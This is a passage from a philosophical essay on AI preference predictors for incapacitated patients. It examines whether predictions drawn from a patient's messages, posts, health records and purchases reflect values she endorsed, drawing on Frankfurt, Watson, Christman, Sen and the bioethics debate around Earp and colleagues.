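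Starke and Jox also object to using even a perfectly accurate model, because they hold that only another autonomous agent, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect a person's autonomy. This seems to be an objection to letting a machine make the decision. It is less clear why a husband, who is an autonomous agent, should not use a machine's prediction as he might use a brain scan. Starke and Jox expect that if predictors proved more accurate than surrogates, no surrogate would feel able or be allowed to disregard them, so the machine would decide in practice. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how hospitals would behave, and rules about who decides might prevent it.

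In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues reply by distinguishing two meanings of "understand". One is a subjective experience of seeing how things fit together, which a language model probably lacks. The other is thinner and doesn't require consciousness, and some theorists think computer systems can understand a process of reasoning in this sense. Earp and colleagues doubt that a predictor needs either kind of understanding to be useful. Some preferences may not come from reasoning at all, and doctors already use treatments they know work without fully knowing why.

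Their charge of a double standard rests on a comparison with a husband who correctly reports S's wishes without knowing her reasons. But he only passes on what S told him, and she had already used her reasons to form her wishes when she spoke. A recording of the conversation would do just as well, and it wouldn't need to appreciate her reasons either. A model working from her emails about other subjects has no such statement to pass on.

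Even a messenger may need to know the reasons for a person's wishes if circumstances have changed. Suppose S watched an aunt suffer with a feeding tube and then told her husband that she would never want one. If her reason was the pain, it may not apply once she is no longer aware. A husband who knew only her conclusion might repeat it accurately and still be wrong about what she would want now. So even someone who thinks a correct prediction is enough has cause to care about a person's reasons, because knowing them can help predict what that person would want in new situations.

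A fairer comparison would be with a relative who has to infer what S would want. If S had never mentioned feeding tubes, her mother might say, "She would hate this. I can't explain why, but I know my daughter." It would be harsh to call the mother disrespectful, even though she isn't reporting anything S said and can't give S's reasons. The charge of a double standard is therefore a serious one here. John could reply that the mother is at least trying to think as S would. But if that is the difference, the complaint against the machine is no longer that it can't give S's reasons, since her mother can't either.

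The better comparison weakens the argument of Earp and colleagues, because the mother's guess lacks the authority of S's own answer, which the husband's report carried. If her guess deserves weight, it is because she is likely to be right, and the same would be true of the machine's guess.

### What the personalised predictor gains on this view

If the correct-answer view is right, S's emails have no special status as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for patients like S, a model adapted to each patient's own writing is right 70% of the time and a population predictor 75%. If the two disagree about S and nobody has further evidence, her family should give more weight to the population predictor. If the two were equally reliable, the family would have no reason to prefer the one that used her emails. If other people's survey answers or S's takeaway orders would make the personalised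 predictor more accurate, its designers should add them.

Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, calls the question of which inputs to allow the "scope" problem. For John, the answer depends partly on how the patient saw herself. On the correct-answer view, designers could answer this question by testing which inputs improve the predictions, apart from separate concerns such as privacy.

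Personal data could still be very valuable on this view. S's remark that her uncle's doctors gave up on him too soon might be a good reason to think that she differed from most women like her. But the remark would be valuable only because it helped her family work out her wishes, and a statistic that helped them as much would be just as valuable.

This view also narrows the case that Earp and colleagues made for their design in 2024. They claimed three main advantages over the population predictor: their design would probably be more accurate, it could predict a wider range of preferences, and it would be less open to objections about autonomy. On the correct-answer view, only the first two support the design, because the objections about autonomy had little force to begin with. Earp and colleagues don't take a position on how strong these objections are, and say only that they count for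 less against the personalised predictor. Wendler co-wrote the paper, and the argument he had made with Jardas and Wasserman two years earlier implies that the population predictor had no failure of respect for personal data that needed fixing.

Their claim that the predictions would reflect S's own reasons and values "more directly" is therefore hard to reconcile with the correct-answer view. It may mean only that the predictions would be right more often. But if it means that a prediction from S's emails would respect her more than an equally reliable one from a survey, it needs some other account of what makes a value hers.

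## The view that values are a person's own only if the person endorses them

Some philosophers would say that a desire or value is a person's own only if she accepts it, on reflection, as one to act on. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish he didn't, and most people would hesitate to call smoking one of his values. On this view, a model could read everything S ever wrote, accurately describe what moved her, and still base its prediction on a value that was not hers.

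Suppose S's messages were different from the ones about the loan and the manager. For ten years she did almost everything her parents wanted. She studied accountancy because her father thought it was safe, married in their church, and gave up a flat in another city because her mother cried about it. Each time she wrote warmly to her parents, then told a friend a few days later that she was sick of living like this. Her parents now want tube feeding to continue. A model adapted to these messages predicts that S would agree, because going along with her parents is the clearest pattern in them. Suppose also that the prediction is correct, and S would say yes if she could speak for an hour with her parents at the bedside.

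### Wanting a desire to win

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be her will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving because he thinks it would help him understand them, but who doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

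Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, struggles against it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, but he sides with the desire to stay off it, which in Frankfurt's view makes that desire more truly his own. The wanton addict follows whichever desire is stronger and doesn't care which one that is. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. All three might leave the same record of purchases.

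S could have been like any of them, because her complaint to her friend, "I'm sick of living like this," fits all three cases. If she wanted to stop being ruled by her wish to please her parents, that wish was like the unwilling addict's craving, and a prediction based on it would describe her will but nothing she had made her own. But her resentment doesn't prove this. She may have resented her parents for asking so much and still wanted to be the kind of daughter who says yes. Or she may have complained without having any settled view.

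Frankfurt's account has a well-known difficulty. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why S's wish to be less obliging should have more authority than her wish to oblige. If it has authority because she wants that wish to prevail, the same question arises about this further desire. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. That is a fair description of someone who has made up her mind, but it doesn't explain why doing so gives the desire its authority.

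### Judging something worth doing

Gary Watson pressed this difficulty in *Free Agency* (1975) and proposed to start from values instead. To value something, in his sense, is to judge it good or worth doing, and many desires involve no such judgement. A mother bathing a screaming child may feel a sudden urge to drown the child. A squash player losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. Neither thinks the act is at all good or worth doing, however strong the urge.

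Watson therefore distinguishes two systems in a person. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what would be best to do. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two mostly overlap, but when they differ, she does something she doesn't think best.

On this account, S's messages would need to contain different evidence. Watson thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. So the main question would be whether S, on reflection, judged it best to give way. Suppose she had told her friend, "I hate it, but they gave up everything for me and it's right that I do this." Pleasing her parents would then be one of her values, and her resentment would only show how hard giving way was for her. If she had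 written, "I should have said no, and I'm a coward," her wish to please them would be only a desire she usually acted on.

Even in the first case, her value might not apply to tube feeding. She may have thought that her parents' wishes should influence where she lived, but not whether doctors kept her alive.

Watson himself later doubted that a person's values are always what she judges best. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he accepted that someone can fully embrace a course of action without judging it best. Philosophers often cite Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, and thinks himself wicked when he can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly has argued that an act like Huck's can express who he is, even though it goes against his judgement. Similarly, S's obligingness might have come from a love for her parents that she was too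 annoyed to acknowledge.

Huck's case makes it hard to believe that a person must endorse everything that deeply matters to her. But a model's designers can't easily use the case to avoid relying on endorsement. Readers are confident that Huck's sympathy reflects who he really is partly because they think his sympathy is right and his principles are monstrous. A designer who judged S's motives in the same way would be using the designer's own values to decide which motives were really S's.

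### How the person came to have the value

Suppose S had written, often and sincerely, that she was happiest when her parents were pleased and wouldn't want to be any different. Frankfurt and Watson would probably count pleasing them as her own value. John Christman would also want to know how she came to be like this. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

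1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If her parents had refused to speak to her for days whenever she disagreed with them, S might have rejected her wish to please them once she saw how they had produced it. The wish would then fail the first condition, however sincerely she had expressed it. If they had taught her that even thinking critically about one's parents was wicked, the wish would fail the second condition, and her contentment with it would be poor evidence that it was her own.

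The S who resented her obligingness might still have seen nothing wrong with how it developed, remembering that her parents worked nights to pay for her schooling. By Christman's 1991 conditions, she could then be autonomous with respect to a desire that Frankfurt would treat as alien to her. Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), depends on whether she would feel alienated from the trait itself when she reflected on its history, so by that version she probably would not count as autonomous.

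To decide whether the value was S's own, one of the three philosophers would ask which desire she wanted to win, another what she judged best, and the third how she would have reacted to the history of her own motives. None of them would settle the matter by counting how often she did what her parents wanted. Her ten years of obliging behaviour are the same whether she chose to put her parents first, as people sometimes do, or acted on a value that was not her own. The model could therefore predict correctly what she would say without showing that the value behind the prediction was hers.

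### Annoni's objection

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, would object even to a model that identified exactly the values S endorsed. He rejects two assumptions that he finds in most of the debate. One is that a surrogate using a personalised predictor can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide. The other is that respecting autonomy amounts to satisfying someone's individual treatment preferences. In his view, giving a patient the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting her self-determination, because she has not determined anything.

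Suppose your sister knows your politics so well that she could fill in your ballot without a mistake. If she votes in your place, your candidate gets the same support you would have given, but you haven't voted. Likewise, the predictor's output wouldn't be a decision by S, even if it were accurate.

Huang and Cong, in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, connect the dispute with a distinction from Buchanan and Brock. Letting people decide for themselves is useful because they are generally the best judges of their own interests. Taking part in a decision is also valuable in itself, whatever the outcome. A good prediction could give S much of the practical benefit, but it can't give her any part in the decision.

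In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni thinks other moral goods could still justify building the predictor. It could honour a patient's unique identity, and it might ease the emotional and cognitive burden on surrogates. Easing that burden doesn't depend on whose values the prediction contains, but honouring the patient's identity surely does. If S despised her own obligingness, keeping her on a feeding tube because of it would be a strange way to honour her identity. So although Annoni wants to move the debate away from autonomy, the question of which values were S's own would return as a question about identity.

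His objection also applies to much more than software. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed German anaesthesiologists and internists and found a wide range of attitudes to AI prediction. They suggest that doctors may have different ideas of autonomy. Doctors who think of it as sovereignty, meaning the patient's own informed decision, may find prediction futile because it doesn't help the patient understand, weigh and express a choice. But these doctors should find a decision by relatives equally futile, since the patient doesn't decide then either. Doctors who think of autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences, could welcome a better prediction.

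If Annoni is right, neither S's husband nor a model can exercise her self-determination. Annoni seems to accept this, because he wants his conclusion to change how doctors and ethicists justify substituted judgment in general. His position is therefore consistent, but less useful for choosing between the husband and the model.

### Whether respect comes in degrees

Earp and colleagues reply here, as they did to Annoni's placebo case in 2025, that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. They want to respect S's *former* autonomy, and they put a specific advance directive first, her more general values second and other people's opinions of her best interests last. They agree with Annoni that respect for autonomy is more than satisfying preferences, and say they know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise.

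Their examples of practices accepted without specific consent include broad consent to tissue research, advance directives, repeat prescriptions for chronic conditions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

These practices count against requiring specific consent at the time of treatment. But in three of them the patient has already signed a directive, agreed to let researchers use her tissue, or accepted a course of medication. S did nothing like this when she wrote to her friend about her parents. Emergency treatment is closest to S's case, since an unconscious stranger may never have agreed to anything. Yet doctors can justify treating him by the benefit to him, without claiming that his own will authorised it. So the examples show that an act of self-determination can still count when it is broad or many years old, but not that self-determination can be respected without any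 such act.

Putting directives first also raises a question about what the degrees measure. If they measured how well a decision matches the patient's values, surrogates should follow a predictor over a directive once the predictor became more accurate than directives. Earp and colleagues don't want this. Funer and Hempeler hold that directives would keep their place even then, because signing one is the patient's own act. They quote Buchanan and Brock's remark that evidence of preferences "does not have the same moral weight as evidence of *deliberate choice*".

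If the degrees of respect for autonomy measure how far the patient herself made the decision, a prediction's place on the scale depends on what it relies on. A model might rely on an email in which S told a friend that she would never want a feeding tube. That prediction comes fairly close to a directive, because S had considered the question and taken a position. A prediction based on her agreeing to a church wedding would be much further away, and one based on her shopping would have nothing to do with any decision of hers about how to live. The claim that "the predictor respects autonomy to some degree" is therefore too general to be true or false.

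The claim that a prediction respects S *more* than a judgement about her best interests also needs a restriction. It holds only if the value behind the prediction is one she endorsed, or at least didn't reject. Suppose the model recommended tube feeding because she always gave in to her parents, while her husband ignored the model and asked what would be good for her. If she had struggled for ten years to stop giving in, it is hard to see how following the model would respect her more. It would give her parents their way again and use her own messages to justify it. Earp and colleagues tend not to distinguish holding a value from endorsing it, but in this case the two lead to different treatments.

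The reply succeeds in a more limited form. A value that S endorsed doesn't lose all its importance because she can't act on it now. Following what she cared about seems more respectful than ignoring it, even though neither is her own decision. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's life, from non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. What someone would have agreed to can help with non-alienation even though it can't replace her say. On this distinction, Annoni is right that a prediction gives S no sovereignty, and Earp and colleagues are right that treatment can still fit or go against her commitments.

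### Preferences about how others find out

Like Tilquin, who wanted her birthplace left out, a man might be happy for his wife to guess his wishes but hate the thought of software searching his messages. Mainz calls his argument from such cases "the objection from higher-order preferences". The man's preference is about how other people discover his desires, whereas Frankfurt's second-order desires are about which of a person's own desires should move them. A person can have one without the other, since the man might endorse every value the software found and still object to the search.

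Mainz raised the objection against the population predictor and claimed only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason not to use the predictor, one that other reasons can outweigh. He thinks the objection is at least as powerful as the earlier ones based on autonomy. It applies with more force to the personalised predictor, since many people would let a hospital enter their age and religion in a form but not read their private letters.

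A natural reply is to make the predictor voluntary, as Earp and colleagues intend. Someone who hates the idea can then refuse, and nobody has to weigh that refusal against a small gain in accuracy. If the family knows that a patient wanted the predictor, using it should be the default. Otherwise, the family should have a say in whether and how to consult it.

Being able to refuse may matter even to people who never do so. Walker (2022) argues that choice is sometimes valuable for symbolic reasons, because offering it to people recognises their equal standing as competent members of society. This value lies in having the opportunity to choose, so a patient who would rather let his doctor decide loses nothing by doing so. A hospital that offered everyone a real chance to accept or decline a predictor would show them this kind of respect.

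S never had that chance. If her family decides for her, the use of the predictor is voluntary for them but not for her, and her husband and parents may disagree about this too. The model could estimate whether she would have objected to its use only by searching her messages, which is what a person who objected would want to prevent. Requiring the patient's permission in advance would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude many of the people the predictor was meant for, because someone who never got round to writing a directive may never get round to authorising a predictor either. A later section discusses what such permission could achieve and whether it lasts when a person's values change.

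### What she would choose, or what fits her commitments

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the personalised predictor should predict the choice a person would make or the choice that best fits her values and fundamental commitments. These are usually the same. They could differ for the S who gave in to her parents. She would say yes with them at the bedside, but her commitments might favour saying no.

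Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that the AI should predict the patient's commitments, not decisions that come from irrational fears, weakness of will or temporary emotional states. They therefore think a morbid fear of needles is not enough reason for surrogates to reject intravenous drugs.

All three accounts of endorsement can explain why this seems right. The patient presumably doesn't want his fear to govern him, as Frankfurt would require for it to count as his own. He doesn't judge that avoiding a needle is worth dying for, so in Watson's terms he desires to avoid it but doesn't value avoiding it. If the fear began when a nurse held him down as a child, Christman would expect him to reject it once he thought about how it arose.

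Suppose three men have refused every injection a doctor has offered them. The first is ashamed of his phobia and has twice asked for sedation so that he could have a vaccine. The second belongs to a religious group that forbids piercing the skin. The third has always been afraid, has never regretted it, and says that a man should be allowed to die with his skin intact. Their medical records might all repeat the same line, "patient declines IV access". Almost everyone would set aside the first man's refusals and respect the second man's. The third man's case is harder because a doctor could easily mistake him for either of the others.

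In *Re MB* (1997), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a pregnant woman who had agreed to a caesarean but could not go through with the anaesthetic injection. The judges held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons, or for no reason at all. But they found that panic about the needle had temporarily taken away her ability to decide, so the operation could lawfully go ahead. Her fear was easier to tell apart from her commitment because she had said she wanted the operation, whereas S left no such statement about her parents.

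### Someone has to decide which patterns count

A predictor that aimed only at S's likely choice could treat every pattern in her messages in the same way, as a clue to what she would say. Once it aims at her commitments, some patterns have to count as her values and others as obstacles to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model found three patterns bearing on the feeding tube:

| Pattern in S's messages | Treatment it favours | Strength |
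|---|---|---|
| Going along with her parents | Continuing tube feeding | 5 |
| Disliking dependence on other people | Stopping | 4 |
| Hoping for the recovery of sick relatives | Continuing tube feeding | 1 |

If all three patterns count as values, continuing wins 6 to 4. If the first is weakness of will, stopping wins 4 to 1. The messages and the strength of each pattern are the same in both cases, so the result depends entirely on whether somebody classifies her obligingness as devotion or weakness.

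A language model would contain no such table, but its designers would face the same decision in other forms. They might leave S's messages to her parents out of the training text, give more weight to what she told her friend, or prompt the model to disregard decisions she made under pressure. They could also let the model work out what her "deeper values" were, in which case the base model and the wording of the prompt would determine what counted as deep. Whichever they chose, the classification would be S's own only if something she said had already settled it.

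Surrogates and doctors make such classifications too, and often have to. A husband who says "she only ever agreed to that to keep her mother quiet" is making one. But her mother can challenge him, and he has to explain why he thinks so. A designer's rule would apply to thousands of patients the designer had never met, and it might look like a technical setting rather than a moral judgement.

People may also mistake a commitment for an irrational fear because it seems foolish. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) warns that preference predictors raise the question of whether to overrule patients' considered preferences, possibly even those of patients who are still competent. Its author doesn't recommend overruling them and calls for a much broader debate. Earp and colleagues would rule it out for competent patients, whose current choices have priority.

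Their position on patients who have lost capacity is less settled. The man in their example refused the needle while competent. If he had put the refusal in an advance directive, surrogates would have to follow it under their 2025 ranking. Because he only refused aloud, surrogates may look past the refusal to his deeper values under their 2026 paper. A written directive may show more reflection than a panicked "no". But if reflection is what matters, a calm spoken refusal should count as much as a signed one.

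### The endorsed life

Phillips and Wendler's "endorsed life" approach (2015) avoids some of these problems. Surrogates who follow it look for the treatment that best fits the life the patient endorsed while she was competent, rather than trying to reconstruct the decision she would have made. So they don't have to imagine S awake and discussing her own unconsciousness, or guess whether her mother's tears would have changed her mind.

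Earp and colleagues say that they did not explicitly invoke this approach, though their proposal shares its core idea of following the patient's earlier values and preferences. Wendler helped to develop both. Both lead to the same treatment in the needle case, since avoiding injections was hardly part of the life the frightened patient endorsed. But endorsement is the central idea of the 2015 approach, while the personalised predictor would work from whatever her data contained. For the S who gave in to her parents, the life her messages showed was different from the life she endorsed.

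Under this approach, people also judge a whole life rather than one desire at a time, which is often easier. S may never have told anyone whether she wanted her wish to please her parents to outweigh her other desires. But if she kept applying for jobs in other cities and told her friend that she was proud of the one month she had lived alone, her husband could reasonably conclude that she endorsed a more independent life than the one she led. Her parents might interpret the evidence differently and point out that she always came home. The approach does not resolve that disagreement, though it gives them a sensible question to discuss.

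A model could help here by finding the messages about the applications and the month alone, which would be a more modest task than predicting S's answer. It would leave the question of endorsement to people who could give reasons for their reading of her, although none of them could ask her.

### If the predicted values are not her own

Even if S's family can learn nothing from a prediction about the values she endorsed, it may still be useful under the best-interests standard. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains that a decision in someone's best interests need not be the one she would have made, and that her interests must amount to more than her preferences, or the standard would be no different from substituted judgment.

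In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this difference to defend predictors against the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They argue that even if a version of the objection they consider implausibly strong were correct, predictors could still make best-interests decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. Such decisions are common in intensive care. They describe this use as a "safe harbour" in which developers could resolve technical and empirical questions while the dispute about autonomy continues.

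The argument works because facts about a person can affect her welfare whether or not she endorses them. The needle patient's fear, for example, may not be one of his values, and it may be a poor reason to let him die. But if he is confused rather than unconscious, an injection could terrify him, so his doctors have good reason to give the drug by mouth if they can, or to numb the skin and have his sister hold his hand. If a model predicted his fear from his records, his doctors would learn something important about his interests, even though the prediction would not show what he valued.

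The same is true of S's obligingness in many situations. If she were awake and distressed, it might matter a great deal that her parents' disapproval upset her more than anything else, even though she hated this about herself. Her doctors could consider it when planning who should be in the room, without having to claim that she endorsed it.

This route offers much less in her actual condition. If she has no awareness, a needle can't frighten her and her parents can't comfort her, so a prediction of what would upset her is of little use. Her interests may still include getting what she wanted, or having her life end in a way that fits how she lived. But anyone who appeals to those interests needs to know which wants and which way of living were hers, which is what the prediction was supposed to establish.

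## Whether personal records show what a person values

A predictor can learn what S wanted only from the records she left, and these may be a poor guide. Her messages could clearly show a value that she rejected. But they have to show that she held a value before anyone can ask whether she accepted it.

Personal records may not show what a person values, for three reasons. Some records give a false impression of the person. Others show behavior that depended more on cost, access or a doctor's habits than on the patient's values. Some of the best evidence of a person's values is never recorded.

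The Bioethics Today editorial gives an example of how personal records can create a false impression of what a patient values. Ms. P is in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis. She has been on a ventilator for almost a week, her kidneys are about to fail, and her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis. They may have watched her quality of life decline, but she tended to present a happy image to her friends. A model adapted to her Facebook posts from three years earlier could predict that a woman who enjoyed life so much would want dialysis.

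A record of what someone did can mislead when circumstances limited their choices. A bus driver might decline cardiac rehabilitation because the clinic is ninety minutes away and each visit would cost him a day's pay. His record would read "patient declined". From a few more entries like this, a model could infer that he dislikes burdensome treatment, though he would go if the clinic were next door. A clinician's default can also mislead. American hospitals generally try to resuscitate a patient unless a doctor has ordered otherwise, so "full code" in a chart may mean that the patient wanted resuscitation or that nobody raised the subject.

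Personal records can omit evidence of what a person values. S's husband might remember that one evening she switched off a documentary about a man in a coma, went out to the garden and stayed there for an hour. She never wrote about it, so a model would have no record of it to use.

### Posts written for an audience

Several commentators on the 2024 proposal for a personalised predictor objected to its use of social media. Rahimzadeh observed that many users post only the version of their lives they want others to see. Ballantyne and Style similarly described posts as typically "a curated view of the person". Berger called the relationship between people's social media use and their social identity "highly complex", which is a reason to doubt posts as evidence but not a claim that they are false. Earp and colleagues answered these commentators in 2026.

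Gligorov and Randall argued that when people express preferences publicly and aren't making an end-of-life decision, fear of reprimand and judgement often affects what they say. For example, a man from a devout family might never post that he would want doctors to let him die, even if he had thought so for years.

According to the Bioethics Today editorial, the platforms' algorithms also shape people's preferences, sometimes by skewing the information they see. People can "like" a post only if it appears in their feed, so their likes partly reflect what the company chose to show them.

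Even so, a curated post can still be evidence of what a person values. Ms. P may have valued not worrying her friends. Someone who posts a photograph from every church service presumably wants others to see her as religious, and people often want others to see in them the values they admire. Curated posts could even reflect what a person endorses more closely than her private behaviour does. But someone has to work out which posts express an ideal and which express only a wish to impress, and the posts alone may not provide enough evidence to tell.

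Earp and colleagues accept that behaviour on social media often does not reflect a person's authentic self, but point out that a predictor could use other sources. They also cite research suggesting that some people express their "true self" better online, especially those who find it hard to open up face to face.

One study they cite, *Can You See the Real Me?* (Bargh, McKenna and Fitzsimons, 2002), defines a person's true self as the traits she believes she has and would like to show others but usually can't. In laboratory experiments, undergraduates who talked to a new partner over the internet conveyed these traits better than those who met face to face. But the critics had in mind people posting under their own names to relatives and colleagues, which is very different from talking to a stranger in a laboratory. The experiments also concerned what someone is like, and showing a stranger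 a trait such as wit doesn't reveal whether a person would want to be put on a ventilator.

In *Expressing the "True Self" on Facebook* (2014), Gwendolyn Seidman used a questionnaire to measure how able people felt to express their true selves online. People who scored higher posted more often, wrote more on other people's walls, and shared more personal and emotional content, even after she controlled for time spent on the site. Earp and colleagues suggest exploring whether developers could use such signs to tell whose social media activity is more authentic.

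That caution is right, because the scale measures a feeling. Someone can feel that she is being herself on Facebook and still leave out her illness, and someone who posts a lot of emotional material may want attention. To support using posts in a predictor, researchers would need to compare what people post with what they say about treatment in a careful private interview, which the studies of the true self did not do.

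Refolo and colleagues mention a better-known finding that algorithms using only Facebook likes can predict personality traits better than spouses can. The same gap affects this finding. A trait such as extraversion is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and two equally extraverted people can disagree about whether life without awareness is worth prolonging.

Earp and colleagues' second reply, which doesn't depend on these studies, is that inauthenticity is not a problem unique to the predictor. Advance care planning, the established way of recording someone's wishes, also encourages people to present themselves well. They may emphasise their religion or devotion to family and play down their wish for personal freedom.

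Any record can misrepresent what a person values, but some may be more reliable than others. A woman filling in an advance directive knows that doctors may act on her answers, so she has a strong reason to be accurate, and a good clinician can ask her what she meant. When she posted a holiday photograph, she had no idea that it might affect her treatment.

### Private messages

Private messages are usually better evidence than posts. People tell close friends things they would hide from an audience, and they often explain their reasons. If S wrote to a friend, "I'd go mad if someone had to wash me," that would be better evidence of how S feels about dependence than a large number of likes.

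But messages to a friend are also written for an audience, and S might write differently to her mother. Many people write to a particular friend mainly when they are miserable, so a model's data would include ten years of complaints and none of the contented weeks between them. Irony can also make messages hard to interpret. "Just shoot me if I end up like Gran" might be a settled view or the kind of thing people say after a bad visit.

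People who live together usually talk in person, so their messages may contain the least about their most important conversations. S's messages to her husband might be almost entirely about milk and train times, while she talked to him about illness only in person.

Other commentators, Rzepiński and colleagues, objected that people also convey preferences through gestures and facial expressions, which written data leave out. Earp and colleagues reply that current models can also work with sound and video. This would help only if recordings existed. But patients may speak less openly to a doctor when they know a machine is listening, as Mertes warned, so recording a conversation to preserve the tone could change what the patient says. Earp and colleagues would record such conversations only with the patient's explicit consent, which protects her privacy but doesn't stop her from choosing her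 words for the recording.

### Health records and purchases

Health records have an advantage over messages because they concern medical decisions with real consequences. If S had twice refused an operation after long discussions, this would be good evidence of how she weighed risk. But her doctors would have written the entries, usually for their own purposes. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, points out that medical records capture institutional perspectives. "Patient declined" is enough for a colleague on the next shift, but it leaves out whether she was frightened, was short of money or needed to get to work.

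The choice itself may also have gone against her values. According to a literature review by Refolo and colleagues, patients make such choices because of emotional distress, fear, poor understanding of the options, or pressure from family, friends or clinicians.

Purchases are less closely related to medicine, but spending money means giving up other uses of it, whereas sending a message may not involve giving up anything. If someone says she values independence and then spends half her savings on adapting her house so that she can live there alone, her spending is evidence that she means it. Most purchases don't provide such evidence, because they depend on income and prices, and people buy things for each other. If S bought nicotine patches for her husband and large-print books for her grandmother, her shopping history would wrongly suggest that she was elderly and smoked.

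### Why choices alone do not reveal values

One might infer what someone wanted from the choices recorded in her health records and purchases. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone, without claims about people's minds. In later terminology, a person reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if she chooses *x* when *y* is also available. If she is consistent, she will never choose *y* in another situation where she could have *x*.

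Amartya Sen argued that we can't tell what a choice means from the choice alone. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl because taking it would deprive someone else. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. By Samuelson's test, her choices reveal that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, but her behaviour makes sense because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

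A hospital could easily misread a past choice if the record leaves out the reason for it. For example, a man of 80 might give up the last intensive care bed during an epidemic so that a younger patient can have it, and his record might say only that he declined intensive care. If he is unconscious two years later, when half the beds are empty, the hospital could wrongly conclude from the record that he would refuse one.

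Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes acting out of commitment, such as a sense of duty, from choosing what one expects to be best for oneself. For example, a woman may go through chemotherapy she dreads because she promised her daughter she would try everything. Her choice expresses the value she places on loyalty to her daughter, but a model given only the record of her chemotherapy might infer that she wanted to live as long as possible.

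Daniel Hausman's main criticism, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

The same problem arises when patients refuse treatment. Imagine two women, Anna and Beth, who will die without an operation. It may lead to recovery or to survival with severe disability. Give death a value of 0 and recovery a value of 100, and let *d* be the value a woman puts on surviving with severe disability. If she believes that her chance of recovery is *p*, and she goes by the average value of the results, she will refuse when

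*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × *d* < 0

With invented numbers, both women refuse:

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery she believes in | 50% | 10% |
| Value she puts on severe disability (*d*) | −150 | −20 |
| Value of the operation, given her belief | −25 | −8 |
| Value of the operation if she believed the chance was 50% | −25 | +40 |

Anna and Beth would have the same records of refusing the operation, so a model given only those records could not distinguish between them. But Anna refuses because she thinks severe disability would be far worse than death, while Beth refuses because she has misunderstood the odds. If the real chance of recovery is 50%, Beth would accept the operation once someone explained this to her, but Anna would still refuse.

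Even if a model predicted Beth's preference correctly, it would still have to infer the value behind it. For Hausman, a preference reflects everything the person considers relevant, so a single ranking could combine Beth's fear of pain, her religion and her wish not to burden her son.

These criticisms apply to relying on choices alone, which the personalised predictor wouldn't have to do. If Beth had messaged a friend that "the surgeon says it's one in ten", the model would have her belief as well as her refusal. Combining someone's writing with her medical record has this advantage only if she wrote about the decision. A series of choices at different prices, or with different risks, would also rule out some explanations.

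### Preferences that adapt

The bus driver still wanted to go to rehabilitation. Other people stop wanting what they can't have, as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He thought it happens without the person's awareness, and he distinguished it from deliberately learning to be content with what is possible.

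Sen often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to show how far adaptation can go. In Singur, near Calcutta, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought the widows reported fewer health problems because they had learned to expect little and to regard their condition as normal.

If a woman like this became unconscious, her records would show few complaints, few requests and little interest in treatment. They might describe her attitudes accurately, but she would have formed those attitudes when nobody was offering her much. A hospital that could now offer her good care would be putting her in a situation she had never been in. Her records would support a prediction that she would refuse the care, but they wouldn't show whether she would still refuse if she believed it was really available to her.

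People should be careful about calling a preference adaptive, because it is easy to dismiss what poor or disabled people say they want by blaming their circumstances. Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that disabled people's satisfaction with their lives counts as adaptive only if one already assumes that disability is bad for them.

The Bioethics Today editorial describes a case in which the person's *earlier* preference seems mistaken. Someone's posts might consistently suggest that he would rather be dead than live with a significant spinal cord injury, yet many people with such injuries find their lives better than they expected. According to the editorial, a "successful" algorithm would reproduce his mistake.

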